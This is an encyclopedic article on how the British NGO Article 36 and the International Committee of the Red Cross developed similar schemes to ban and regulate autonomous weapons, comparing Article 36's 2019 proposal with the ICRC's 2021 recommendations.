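# Article 36 and the Red Cross's 2021 position on autonomous weapons

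## The two organisations and the UN talks, up to 2018

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Navies have used such weapons for decades to shoot down missiles, and since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether international law should limit them. Article 36, a British non-profit with a handful of staff, has put proposals to those talks from the start. So has the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is also outside government but has a role written into the Geneva Conventions. In November 2019 Article 36 published a scheme that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, and in May 2021 the ICRC recommended a closely similar one to states. Both had by then worked on the subject for most of a decade, often in the same meetings and with the same weapons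 as examples, so the similarity alone does not show whether the ICRC borrowed from Article 36. Answering that requires first looking at what each of them held before 2019.

### How an autonomous weapon works

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. Once an officer switches it to automatic mode, its radar scans the sky around the ship, and a computer checks each detected object's speed, and whether it is heading for the ship, against a stored description of an incoming missile. If the object matches, the gun fires without anyone on board selecting that target or ordering the shot.

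The stored description is the target profile, the set of sensor-readable conditions that makes a weapon apply force. It describes a class of things rather than a particular one, so the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike (ICRC, 2021). The officer knows that the gun will shoot at anything that fits the profile and comes within range while the system is on, but learns only afterwards which missile it shot at, when, and from which bearing the missile came. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) contrasts this with a cruise missile, which may fly a long way but which somebody has aimed at a specific target.

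Autonomous weapons do not require artificial intelligence. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) defines them by how the human user relates to the decision to strike, whatever the hardware. The same armed drone can be an ordinary remote-controlled weapon when an operator controls it and part of an autonomous system when a separate computer and sensor direct its fire.

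A profile is only a proxy for the target the user has in mind. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo to diplomats, discusses sensor-fused weapons, which search an area for, say, the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first object that matches. Tractors and school buses have warm engines too, so they could also match. The Phalanx causes less worry because few things over open sea look like an incoming missile, and because its crew understand what will set it off and decide where and for how long it runs. Live supervision is a limited safeguard because, as the ICRC noted in 2018, some of these weapons fire faster than a person can react. A supervisor may only manage to switch one off after it has hit the wrong thing.

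According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), most autonomous weapons are still used against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. The paper warns that militaries are loosening those constraints.

### Article 36

Richard Moyes and Thomas Nash founded Article 36 in Oslo on 21 January 2011. They had worked together on the campaign to ban cluster bombs, and Nash told UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, that they saw no existing organisation free to take up whatever weapon needed attention. Article 36 announced that everyone involved was volunteering their time at first. It has stayed small, listing nine staff and consultants in 2025, several of whom worked only on explosive weapons. Article 36's *Who we are* lists past funders including the foreign ministries of Austria, Ireland, Norway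 and Switzerland, an arms control centre within the British government, and the AI company DeepMind.

The organisation Article 36 is named after article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. States review their own weapons without international oversight, and most have no procedure for doing so, according to Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The organisation's founders started from the premise that individuals and civil society also have an obligation to monitor and challenge the weapons that states use.

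Article 36 is also a campaigning organisation, and in March 2012 it called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots. That October, representatives of seven organisations met in New York and set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition seeking the same ban. Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* lists Article 36 among the nine members of the coalition's steering committee. Article 36 hosted the Campaign's public launch in London in April 2013, and Moyes later coordinated the coalition until 2024.

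### The International Committee of the Red Cross

The ICRC was founded in 1863 and is based in Geneva. It is a private association under Swiss law, but the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which practically every state has joined, allow it to visit prisoners of war and offer its services to the parties to a conflict. To do either, it needs the consent or at least the tolerance of both sides, so it takes no side in a war and usually raises violations with governments in private. The statutes of the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement also ask it to work for the faithful application of international humanitarian law (IHL) and to prepare that law's development. IHL limits how armed conflict is fought and protects people who are not, or are no longer, taking part.

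This is much of the reason states give the ICRC's reading of IHL more weight than a campaign group's. A defence ministry can dismiss Article 36 as a lobby for a ban more easily than it can dismiss the organisation that visits its captured soldiers. The ICRC's lawyers have also written many of the standard reference works. Boulanin relied on the ICRC's 2006 guide to weapon reviews and its commentary on the treaty to explain what the duty to review weapons means.

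The ICRC's views carry weight, but governments remain free to disagree with them. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on when a civilian counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, after years of work with some 50 legal experts. The ICRC (2011) itself recorded that critics had objected to several of the guidance's conclusions, some finding a concept too narrow and others too wide.

Neutrality probably slowed the ICRC down as well. Calling for a treaty that large military powers oppose does more harm to the ICRC than to a campaign group. When the Campaign held its first conference in London in April 2013, the ICRC sent an observer, and Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC on new technologies and warfare* described the ICRC at the time as still considering its position.

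### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Both organisations brought their arguments to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The CCW is a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, including a 1995 protocol that bans blinding lasers. It had 125 parties by 2017, according to Diva International's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017).

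The CCW adopts decisions by consensus, so a single state can stop the others from opening treaty negotiations there, or hold out until they drop a phrase it dislikes. Article 36 complained in 2024 that this lets a few militarised states hold back the majority. The rule's advantage is that any decision has the assent of the countries that build the weapons. Campaigners had avoided the rule before by backing treaties that states negotiated outside the CCW, which banned anti-personnel mines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008). Moyes had co-chaired the coalition behind the cluster munitions ban.

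In late 2013 the CCW's parties agreed to hold a first informal meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Its French chair told Arms Control Today that this was "a first step toward building a common understanding" of the questions. Two more informal meetings followed, in April 2015 and April 2016. In December 2016 a review conference of the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to continue the work. The GGE is a diplomatic forum rather than the small technical panel its name suggests, and Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes it as open to all the parties. It first met from 13 to 17 November 2017, with the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill in the chair.

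Few governments wanted a ban. Boulanin counted eight clear supporters in 2015, including the Holy See and Palestine. By the GGE's first meeting, the Campaign counted 22, according to the news report *UN panel agrees to move ahead with debate on 'killer robots'* (2017). Even if all 22 had been parties to the CCW, more than a hundred other parties had yet to agree to a ban.

### Meaningful human control

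Article 36's best-known contribution to these talks is the phrase "meaningful human control". In March 2013 a British minister told parliament that the operation of weapon systems "will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the next month, sets that promise beside a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence thought it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and believed this could be entirely legal. The two statements were compatible only because "human control" had no settled meaning. Somebody always sets some parameters for a weapon's mission, so even that aircraft could be described as under human control. Article 36 therefore asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks", with three minimum requirements. Those responsible must have adequate information about the target area,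 the reason for any suggested target and the likely effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

"Individual attacks" matters as much here as "meaningful". IHL requires the people who plan an attack to judge whether its target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If a single activation covers a week of strikes across a province, the commander makes one judgement where the law requires many. Article 36 (2016) warned that growing autonomy might stretch the idea of "an attack" in this way until human legal judgement was too diluted to be meaningful. It also argued that, in equally complex environments, a larger area and a longer running time always mean less control, because more can happen that the commander did not foresee.

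The same 2016 paper broke meaningful human control into four elements:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent to its users;
- accurate information for the user about the aim of the attack, how the weapon works and the surroundings it will operate in;
- a decision by a person, made while that information still holds, and some means of stepping in afterwards;
- a framework of accountability, which reaches beyond the commander to those who make and maintain the system.

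Under the second of these Article 36 already wrote of target "profiles", where its 2013 memo had spoken of "proxy indicators".

Critics found "meaningful" vague. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as open to interpretation, and that the adjective showed what states had to negotiate. The reply is fair, but it concedes much of the criticism. The four elements list what to consider without specifying how small an area must be or how much information is enough, so a government could endorse all of them and keep buying the same weapons. This openness may also have helped the phrase spread. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, credits Article 36 with coining the term and records that civil society and some states had taken it up.

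Article 36 wanted the phrase in a treaty. British ministers said existing IHL was sufficient. The 2013 paper argued that if Britain thought fully autonomous weapons unlawful, it should support an instrument that made this explicit, and if it thought them lawful, the need for a new rule was even greater. At the first CCW meeting on the subject, in May 2014, Boillot (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, asked on Article 36's behalf for a new legal instrument with a positive obligation of meaningful human control, which would "by doing so" prohibit systems that lacked it. Boillot did not propose a separate ban on weapons that target people.

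### The ICRC from 2011 to 2018

The ICRC made its first public statements on the subject in 2011. That September its president, Jakob Kellenberger, gave a speech at a meeting on humanitarian law in San Remo, which appears in Kellenberger and Spoerri's *International Humanitarian Law and New Weapon Technologies* (2012). He used the word "autonomous" only for weapons that could learn or adapt, and said that nobody had yet built one. He called sentry guns and sensor-fused munitions "automated". In its report to the Red Cross and Red Crescent conference later that year, the ICRC doubted that engineers could ever program a truly autonomous weapon to follow IHL. It added that current norms "might need to be elaborated", but did not call for new law.

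In the following years the ICRC began to define an autonomous weapon by its "critical functions", selecting and attacking targets, however simple the software. This definition included a ship's missile-defence gun, which the 2011 one had excluded. The change shifted the debate from future robots to weapons that navies already owned, and the ICRC could ask their users how they kept control. It did so at an expert meeting in March 2016 with 20 states and 14 individual specialists. The meeting's report, ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), presents experience with existing weapons as a guide to where the limits should lie. Article 36 had urged states to reason from existing weapons in its November 2013 memo, but the approach is fairly obvious, so the match proves little about who learned from whom. Article 36 did draw at least one idea from an ICRC meeting. Its 2016 paper quotes the lawyer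 Marco Sassòli, speaking at the meeting in 2014, for the point that IHL addresses only human beings.

From 2015 the ICRC urged states to agree limits on autonomous weapons. It later said it had left open whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. In April 2016 the ICRC (2016) told the CCW that its views "continue to evolve". Its statement to the GGE's first meeting in November 2017, *Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, was more urgent, saying that states "must now work to establish limits".

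The ICRC's 2018 ethics report went furthest. It followed a two-day round table with fourteen outside experts in August 2017, and its main concern is what people lose when a machine process replaces a human decision to kill. The argument from agency is that there must be a direct link between a person's reasons for activating a weapon and what the weapon then does, and that it is "not enough" for humans to have built it and switched it on. The argument from dignity is that how someone is killed matters as well as whether they are killed. A third argument is that people cannot pass moral responsibility to a machine. The opposing argument is that precise and reliable weapons might spare more civilians than soldiers do. The ICRC replied that such benefits depend on design and use, while the ethical objections hold however good the technology becomes.

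The ICRC used the Martens Clause to link ethics to law. Under this provision from 1899, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" protect people where no treaty does. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon unlawful. The report cites a 2017 Ipsos poll as a rough sign of public conscience. In the poll, 56 per cent of 11,500 respondents in 25 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 24 per cent supported them. The ICRC cautions, however, that public opinion is not the same as public conscience.

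The ICRC concluded that the ethical concerns were sharpest for anti-personnel autonomous weapons, those that apply force to people rather than objects, and could "perhaps" preclude them altogether. Article 36's papers of 2013 to 2016 had emphasised control over attacks, whatever the target, although Article 36 did ask in its 2013 memo whether mechanical "kill decisions" were consistent with human dignity. The ICRC's published thinking on anti-personnel weapons in 2018 was if anything more developed than Article 36's, and the issue became a central part of both organisations' later schemes.

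Elsewhere the report is close to Article 36's work. It treats "meaningful", "effective" and "appropriate" human control as names for one requirement, and it lists predictability, area, duration and the ability to intervene among the things that secure it. Nobody from Article 36 is on the list of participants in the 2017 round table, but Heather Roff of Arizona State University, who had helped to develop the thinking behind Article 36's 2016 paper, was there, as was Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, another member of the Campaign's steering committee. Roff could have introduced Article 36's ideas at the meeting, but they had been in circulation at the CCW for almost four years, so the ICRC did not need to learn of them from her. The ICRC also had its own source for the point about time, since the report compares autonomous weapons with landmines, which stay active long after the people who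 laid them have lost any control over whom they hit.

The two still differed over the form the limits should take. Article 36 had asked for a treaty in 2013 and 2014, and in *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016) it pressed the British government to support negotiations on new law. The ICRC's 2018 report called on states to "work urgently to establish limits" but did not say that the limits had to be law. As late as March 2019, the ICRC told the GGE only that autonomous weapons raised the question of whether new "policies, standards or rules are needed".

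## 2019 to early 2021: two similar schemes take shape

Article 36 made a statement at the GGE's March 2019 session and expanded it into an outline for a treaty, which it published that November as a three-page policy note by Richard Moyes. In the note, Article 36 proposed to bring a broad category of weapons under one instrument, ban two kinds within that category, and attach obligations to the design and use of the rest. Most of the reasoning is in two longer Article 36 papers, *Target profiles*, which Moyes wrote in August 2019, and *Targeting people*, which the researcher Maya Brehm wrote in November 2019.

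### Article 36's structure

The broad category covers every weapon that applies force based on sensor data when no person has evaluated that data or set the time and place of the strike. Moyes reached it by comparing artillery shells with naval mines. A gunner works out where the target is before firing, so a shell applies force to a "where and when", while a mine applies force to a "what", meaning anything that matches its target profile. Moyes took this distinction partly from remarks Heather Roff made at the CCW in 2016.

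Several governments wanted the talks to cover a narrower range of weapons. France said that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. Germany wanted to discuss only systems that act "without reference to a set of pre-defined goals". Either approach would have excluded existing missile-defence guns, and Article 36 suspected that some states were protecting weapons they already owned. Moyes replied that every narrower definition still describes a weapon that senses, analyses and applies force with no person involved between those steps. States could therefore agree on the large category first and argue later about which parts of it to ban. He then reused Germany's definition to describe a kind of system that should be prohibited.

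The first ban would cover all systems that use sensors to identify people as targets. One of Brehm's reasons is that such weapons will hit the wrong people. Whether someone is a fighter, or has just surrendered, depends on circumstances that sensors detect poorly, and detecting a rifle is not enough to tell. Soldiers could clear civilians out of the area first, but anyone found inside would then have to show that they are not a target, whereas the law requires an attacker who is in doubt to presume that a person is protected. Moyes added that clearing out civilians does not protect a soldier who is wounded inside the zone and can no longer lawfully be attacked.

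Brehm's other main reason is that a person deciding whether to kill can explain the decision, answer for it, and choose not to shoot, while a weapon that fires when sensor data match a profile can do none of this. This would hold even if the weapon never made a mistake. In Article 36's view, killing this way reduces the victim to a set of data points. Article 36 also cited as precedents the bans on exploding bullets, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines, which states adopted because of what these weapons do to people. Similar weapons for use against objects remain legal.

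The ban applies to target profiles that describe people, so it doesn't cover a missile that matches the heat shape of a tank, even if the missile kills the crew. Moyes wrote that opposing profiles of people differed from opposing harm to people. This makes the rule fairly easy to apply, since designers know whether they have built a profile of a person or of a vehicle. The rule fits the ethical argument less well, because nobody considered the tank's crew as individuals either. Brehm conceded that many of the objections also apply to weapons aimed at objects, but thought such weapons might be "justifiable in limited circumstances", which still had to be defined.

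The second ban would cover systems so complex that nobody can meaningfully control them. Article 36 gave two examples:

- machine learning has built the target profile, so that commanders do not know which characteristics will trigger the weapon and cannot judge what else might set it off;
- the profile changes inside the weapon after someone has put it into use, and no commander approves the change.

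Moyes illustrated this with an anti-personnel mine that explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms and an anti-vehicle mine that explodes under more than 150. Even a profile this simple can surprise its makers. Sports scientists at Loughborough University found that a skipping child can press down with more than 150 kilograms. But anyone can test a spring and work out what else is heavy enough to compress it. A neural network trained on pictures of tanks may respond to something that looks nothing like a tank to a human, so testers cannot list everything else that would trigger it. In the second example, a commander makes a legal judgement about one profile and the weapon then attacks on the basis of another. Moyes did not object to changing profiles between missions if reviewers had approved them and the commander understood them.

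The machine-learning example is the most demanding part of the scheme. Read strictly, it would rule out most image recognition in weapons that fire by themselves, including software that might tell a tank from a bus better than a heat sensor can. As worded, the ban depends on what the commander knows rather than on the technique, but Article 36 did not say how much the commander must know.

Users of weapons that fall outside both bans would have positive obligations. They would have to limit the area and duration of an attack so that they could still make a legal judgement about particular circumstances, and understand what might trigger the weapon besides the intended target. In August Article 36 had also suggested controls on the number of strikes in one attack, and a rule that users must not rely on the weapon to recognise and spare civilians. Delegates had sometimes imagined a weapon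 that switches itself off when it detects an ambulance. Moyes objected that the law presumes things to be civilian until there is evidence otherwise, while such software would protect only what it could recognise. A commander who trusted the software might also attack in places they would otherwise have avoided. Moyes thought it was easier to manage a ship's gun that stops firing when an aircraft crosses its line of fire.

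None of these obligations contains a figure for area, time or number of strikes. The November note instead offers questions for governments, such as whether a weapon may select groups of people by perceived race, gender or age. Many states said existing law was sufficient, and to answer the questions they would have to explain what they thought that law required.

In October 2020, Article 36's leaflet *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems* applied the structure to real weapons. The Super aEgis II, a sentry gun, would be illegal in its automatic mode because it fires on sensing a person. The Phalanx, which defends ships against missiles, would stay legal under obligations that match what some navies already do. Keeping it legal was politically useful, since few naval powers would have joined a treaty that outlawed such defences. Brimstone, an anti-tank missile that can search a set area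 for vehicles, would also stay legal. The leaflet explicitly extended the first ban to non-lethal weapons.

### The ICRC's work in the same months

The ICRC approached the subject through engineering. It held a round table with specialists in robotics and artificial intelligence in June 2018 and submitted its conclusions to the GGE in August 2019. ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is how it will perform in a particular situation. All autonomous weapons are somewhat unpredictable because their surroundings trigger them. Machine learning adds to this unpredictability, since users often cannot tell how the system gets from its input to its output. Article 36 based its second ban on the same worry, but the ICRC only repeated its call for urgent limits and did not name a weapon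 to prohibit. The ICRC had held its round table more than a year before *Target profiles* came out, so it did not need that paper to raise the problem.

A longer report followed in June 2020, written jointly with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, wrote for themselves and not officially for the ICRC. They sorted the means of keeping human control into three kinds:

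- **control over the weapon's parameters**, such as the type of target, the area and time of operation, the size of the blast, and a fail-safe that shuts the weapon down;
- **control over the environment**, for example by keeping civilians out with fences, warnings or an exclusion zone at sea;
- **control through human–machine interaction**, so that someone supervises the weapon and can step in or switch it off.

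How much of each a user needs depends on the target. A warship is military by nature and will still be military an hour after someone activates the weapon. A bridge is a lawful target only while destroying it would bring a military advantage, so matching a bridge to a target profile can't establish that attacking it is lawful, and someone has to keep watching. A person's status can change even faster, since a soldier can surrender in seconds. Boulanin and colleagues concluded that a weapon aimed at people would probably need close supervision in all circumstances, perhaps so close that an operator controls each shot, which would make it a remote-controlled weapon rather than an autonomous one. This conclusion is close to Article 36's first ban, and they listed excluding human targets among the possible measures, but they did not call for a prohibition.

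They were also frank about how badly people supervise machines. After American Patriot air-defence batteries hit friendly forces in two incidents in Iraq in 2003, their commander described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The report borrows a staffing formula from research on robots:

$$N_h = N_v + N_p + 1$$

Here $N_h$ is the number of people needed, $N_v$ the number of vehicles and $N_p$ the number of payloads they carry, with one more person as safety officer. One drone with one payload would therefore need three people, which removes much of the staff savings that make autonomy attractive.

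The two bodies differed on supervision. In 2019, the ICRC called supervision and the ability to switch a weapon off "absolute minimum requirements". Elizabeth Minor of Article 36 thought states were giving such measures too much weight. In *'Autonomous' weapons* (2020), she argued that self-destruction or a recall link may help limit how long a weapon runs, but that states should first agree on the principle that users control the time, place and target of each attack.

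They also differed on legal form. Article 36 wanted a treaty, while Boulanin and colleagues wrote of "rules, standards or best practices", although they expected the limits to work best if states framed them around specific types of weapon, the circumstances of use, and human supervision. In June 2020, the ICRC's joint work contained most of what Article 36 wanted from its positive obligations, along with strong doubts about the weapons Article 36 wanted to ban. It did not yet divide weapons into those to ban and those to regulate.

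### Citations, meetings and shared words

Boulanin and colleagues cited Moyes's earlier work to explain how "human control" had entered the debate. They cited *Target profiles* and *Targeting people* together to support the point that a weapon aimed at people treats human life as data. Neither their introduction nor their chapter on legal, ethical and operational needs cites the November 2019 policy note, in which Article 36 laid out the structure of a treaty. The ICRC's August 2019 working paper does not cite Article 36 at all, but that means little, because the paper is a three-page summary whose only note refers readers to the full ICRC report.

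Article 36 had taken part of its ethical argument from the ICRC. Moyes quoted the ICRC's 2018 work on ethics when he wrote about human dignity. Article 36 cited the same work repeatedly in Brehm's paper, and supported a ban by pointing to the ICRC's hint that anti-personnel autonomous weapons might be ruled out. The order of events is fairly clear. The ICRC raised the possibility in 2018, Article 36 proposed it as a treaty rule in 2019, and the ICRC's co-authors cited Article 36's reasoning in 2020.

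The obligation about timing also draws on an ICRC statement. In March 2019 the ICRC told the GGE that legal assessments must be "reasonably proximate in time" to the attack. Moyes quoted the statement in August and proposed that the use of force be "sufficiently proximate" to the human judgement behind it.

The shared term "target profile" is only limited evidence that the ICRC drew on Article 36, because the ICRC could have picked it up elsewhere. Article 36 had written of target "profiles" in 2016 and was using the full term by August 2019. The ICRC was using it by June 2020, in the report with SIPRI. But Article 36 traced the term's arrival in the CCW to a British statement of March 2019 about limiting a machine's "target sets or profiles". The GGE chair's draft conclusions of June 2019 listed target profiles among the things users could constrain, and the arms trade also used the term.

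The two bodies had direct contact. The ICRC's report on its March 2016 expert meeting includes a paper by Moyes on "meaningful human control over individual attacks", so the ICRC had published Article 36's central argument three years before the policy note. Moyes was also one of 29 people whom the ICRC and SIPRI thanked for taking part in the June 2019 Stockholm workshop behind their joint report. The workshop fell between his March statement to the GGE and *Target profiles*. Ideas could have passed either way, but the acknowledgements do not record who said what.

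Brehm had links to both Article 36 and the ICRC. As a researcher at the Geneva Academy, Brehm thanked Moyes and the ICRC's Neil Davison for comments on a draft of *Defending the Boundary* (2017). Brehm then wrote *Targeting people* for Article 36 in 2019, and later reviewed the ICRC and SIPRI report, which Davison co-wrote, before it was published. Davison and his co-authors therefore knew Article 36's case for banning weapons that target people, and these links are good evidence that they had considered it. This does not show that the argument persuaded them, and they also had the ICRC's own 2018 work to draw on.

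### Others with a similar structure

By late 2020 other groups also wanted bans on some weapons and rules for the rest. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots published elements for a treaty in the same month as the policy note. Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), written with a Harvard law clinic that had helped to prepare those elements, describes a treaty with three parts. States would accept a general obligation to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, ban both weapons that by their nature lack such control and weapons whose target profiles represent people, and accept positive obligations covering everything else. Apart from the general obligation, this is nearly Article 36's scheme. The resemblance is not evidence that the two schemes were developed independently, because Article 36 sat on the Campaign's steering committee and Human Rights Watch cited *Target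 profiles* when it explained the second ban.

The German army came closer to an independent case in a position paper of October 2019. It singled out autonomous weapons meant mainly to kill people, but suggested that banning those would be enough. Brehm criticised the paper for leaving out non-lethal weapons and weapons aimed at objects.

Governments as a whole had agreed only on the 11 Guiding Principles, which the CCW's parties adopted in 2018 and 2019. These affirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, but they do not ban anything. Article 36's *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems* (2019) attributes this limited agreement to the consensus rule, under which states could not make the political choices that a structure requires. Article 36 wanted a large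 enough group of states to move ahead with a common approach. The ICRC and SIPRI authors viewed the principles more favourably, as a sign that states accepted some limit on autonomy.

Before the GGE's session of September 2020, states and the ICRC sent in about 30 submissions, many of them commentaries on the principles. Minor compared the states' papers with Article 36's structure and found parts of that structure in many of them. At least 14 mentioned limits on time or area, and Switzerland proposed restricting target profiles according to the surroundings. In a joint paper, nine states, including Austria, Brazil, Germany and Mexico, acknowledged the value of combining positive and negative obligations. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, asked for a treaty with "prohibitions and regulations". Minor cautioned that the states cited did not necessarily support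 Article 36's proposals.

Human Rights Watch reported that at least 30 of the 46 states that spoke at the session used the term "human control", and at least 13 objected to the use of autonomous weapons against people. The ICRC also spoke about such use, and Minor recorded that it favoured a broad scope for the discussion. Chile proposed banning weapons that humans cannot control and weapons that make life-or-death decisions, which is close to Article 36's two bans. Human Rights Watch's conclusion that most CCW parties wanted a new treaty is generous, since only 56 of the 125 parties attended and one of those, the United States, opposed binding rules.

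All this makes it harder to credit the ICRC's later scheme to Article 36 alone. An ICRC lawyer who followed the September session would have heard the idea of combining bans and regulations from governments, whose support a treaty would need. Some of them may have got the idea from Article 36 or the Campaign, which had lobbied them for years, but the Non-Aligned Movement's wording is too general to trace to a source.

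Russia had stayed away from the session and later insisted that the meeting had "no official status" because some delegates had joined online. The dispute contributed to the postponement of the CCW's annual meeting that November, and the parties did not settle their dates for 2021 until April.

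## May 2021: the ICRC's recommendations compared with Article 36's scheme

On 12 May 2021 the ICRC's president, Peter Maurer, told diplomats in an online briefing that states should adopt new legally binding rules on autonomous weapons. Since 2015 the ICRC had asked for internationally agreed limits without specifying their legal form. It was now "convinced" that these limits should be law, and it named two kinds of weapon to ban.

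### The recommendations

The ICRC asked states for:

- a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose design or manner of use leaves people unable to understand, predict and explain their effects well enough;
- a ban on autonomous weapons that someone designs or uses to apply force against people;
- regulation of all other autonomous weapons through a combination of four kinds of limit.

States could limit the weapon's targets, for example to military objectives by nature, meaning objects that are military in themselves, like tanks or incoming missiles. They could also limit how long the weapon runs, over what area and on what scale, so that a person can still exercise judgement about a specific attack. They could restrict its use to situations where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and require effective supervision by someone able to step in and switch the weapon off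 in time.

The ICRC stated the bans more firmly than the limits. The words "such as" introduced both the restriction of targets to military objectives by nature and the restriction of use to places without civilians, so a treaty could contain milder versions and still follow the recommendation. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer said the proposals needed elaboration and invited governments to comment on them.

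The ICRC wanted binding rules to provide legal certainty and stability, and feared that military practice would otherwise erode IHL's protections. It also saw states' views converging after the GGE's 2020 session, and called the CCW review conference due later in 2021 a key moment. In its view, political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria could still complement a treaty.

### What the law already forbids and what the ICRC would add

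In a background paper issued with the position, the ICRC presented the ban on unpredictable weapons largely as a clarification of existing law. Customary IHL, which binds states whether or not they have joined a given treaty, already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective or whose effects nobody can limit. Commanders can do neither if they cannot reasonably anticipate what will trigger a weapon. They also cannot explain afterwards why it struck a particular person, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. Government lawyers who review the weapon before its use have the same difficulty anticipating what will trigger it. The ICRC again blamed machine learning in particular, partly because it can let a weapon change its targeting during use. A treaty would help settle which weapons the existing prohibition covers.

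The ICRC made a weaker legal claim about weapons that target people. It said it was "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which they would not pose a significant risk of IHL violations, but it did not say that IHL already forbids all of them. Its reasons were that sensors cannot reliably identify who is protected and that a person's protected status can change within seconds.

A high risk of violations does not justify a complete ban without an ethical argument. The ICRC repeated its 2018 concerns about agency, responsibility and dignity. Like Article 36, it stressed that a person can choose not to shoot, and it called targeting people by profile "death by algorithm". It cited the treaty banning anti-personnel mines as a precedent and said that, apart from such mines, it knew of no anti-personnel autonomous weapons in use. If that was right, most armies would be giving up a future option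 rather than weapons they already had.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC proposed limits that most armed forces already followed. It preferred targets that are military by nature, partly because a civilian vehicle used by soldiers can look identical to any other civilian vehicle. Every attack must comply with IHL, but IHL has no general rule that autonomous weapons may target only warships and missiles, or operate only where there are no civilians. The ICRC wanted to make these practices binding because it expected armed forces to relax them. Many remote-controlled weapons can already find targets by themselves, and letting them fire by themselves might take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine.

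### The two schemes side by side

| | Article 36, 2019 | ICRC, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Weapons that apply force based on sensor data when no person has evaluated the data or set the time and place | Weapons that select targets and apply force without human intervention after a person activates them |
| Unpredictability | Ban on systems too complex for meaningful control, such as those with opaque machine-learned profiles or profiles that change in use without a commander's approval | Ban on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain |
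| People as targets | Ban on systems that use sensors to identify people as targets | Ban on weapons that someone designs or uses to apply force against people |
| Duties on other systems | Understand the target profile; control area, duration and number of strikes; keep the legal judgement close in time to the attack | Limit targets, area, duration, scale and situations of use; supervise the weapon and be able to deactivate it |
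| Human control | "Meaningful human control" | "Human judgement and control" |
| Use outside armed conflict | Options drafted for hostilities, with a warning that human rights law may not allow some of them | Argument based on armed conflict and IHL, with no separate rules for policing |

The two proposals have almost the same scope, but their bans on unpredictable weapons differ more. Article 36 defined its ban by how a system is built, while the ICRC defined its ban by whether people can foresee the system's effects, which also depend on where it is used. The effects of a munition that seeks warm engines may be predictable in an empty desert and unpredictable in a city. The ICRC's ban would cover its use in the city, whereas Article 36 would deal with that use through the positive obligations in its scheme.

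The ICRC was stricter about targets. Its suggested restriction would put a bridge, or a hotel where troops are staying, off limits to autonomous weapons even when these are lawful targets. Article 36 had no such rule. In *Target profiles*, it suggested only that a weapon whose profile matches both civilian and military objects should not be used where the two mix, or that users should first clear civilians from the area. A weapon with a very precise profile could therefore operate near civilians under Article 36's scheme, but not under a strict version of the ICRC's.

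The ICRC's 2021 recommendations include no equivalent of Article 36's rule against relying on the weapon to spare civilians. The ICRC did say in its later paper on autonomous weapons and IHL that a weapon's technical features do not by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

The ICRC did not use the phrase "meaningful human control" in either the position or the background paper. The omission matters less than the phrase's long history at the CCW might suggest, because Article 36 had said that its 2019 structure did not require states to settle what human control is.

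The background paper has 18 notes, and the first ten cite only UN, ICRC and SIPRI documents, including the ICRC's joint report with SIPRI. Article 36 appears once, in note 14, where the ICRC cited *Targeting people* and a Human Rights Watch report to show that civil society shared its ethical concerns. The ICRC cited neither *Target profiles* nor the policy note in which Article 36 set out its full structure. ICRC staff could easily have known of both, since *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), by the political scientist Frank Sauer, cites all three papers and had appeared in the ICRC's own journal that February. The notes show that the ICRC knew Article 36's case against targeting people, but they don't establish where it got the structure, because an organisation that mostly cites its own work may leave out other influences.

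### Four weapons under both schemes

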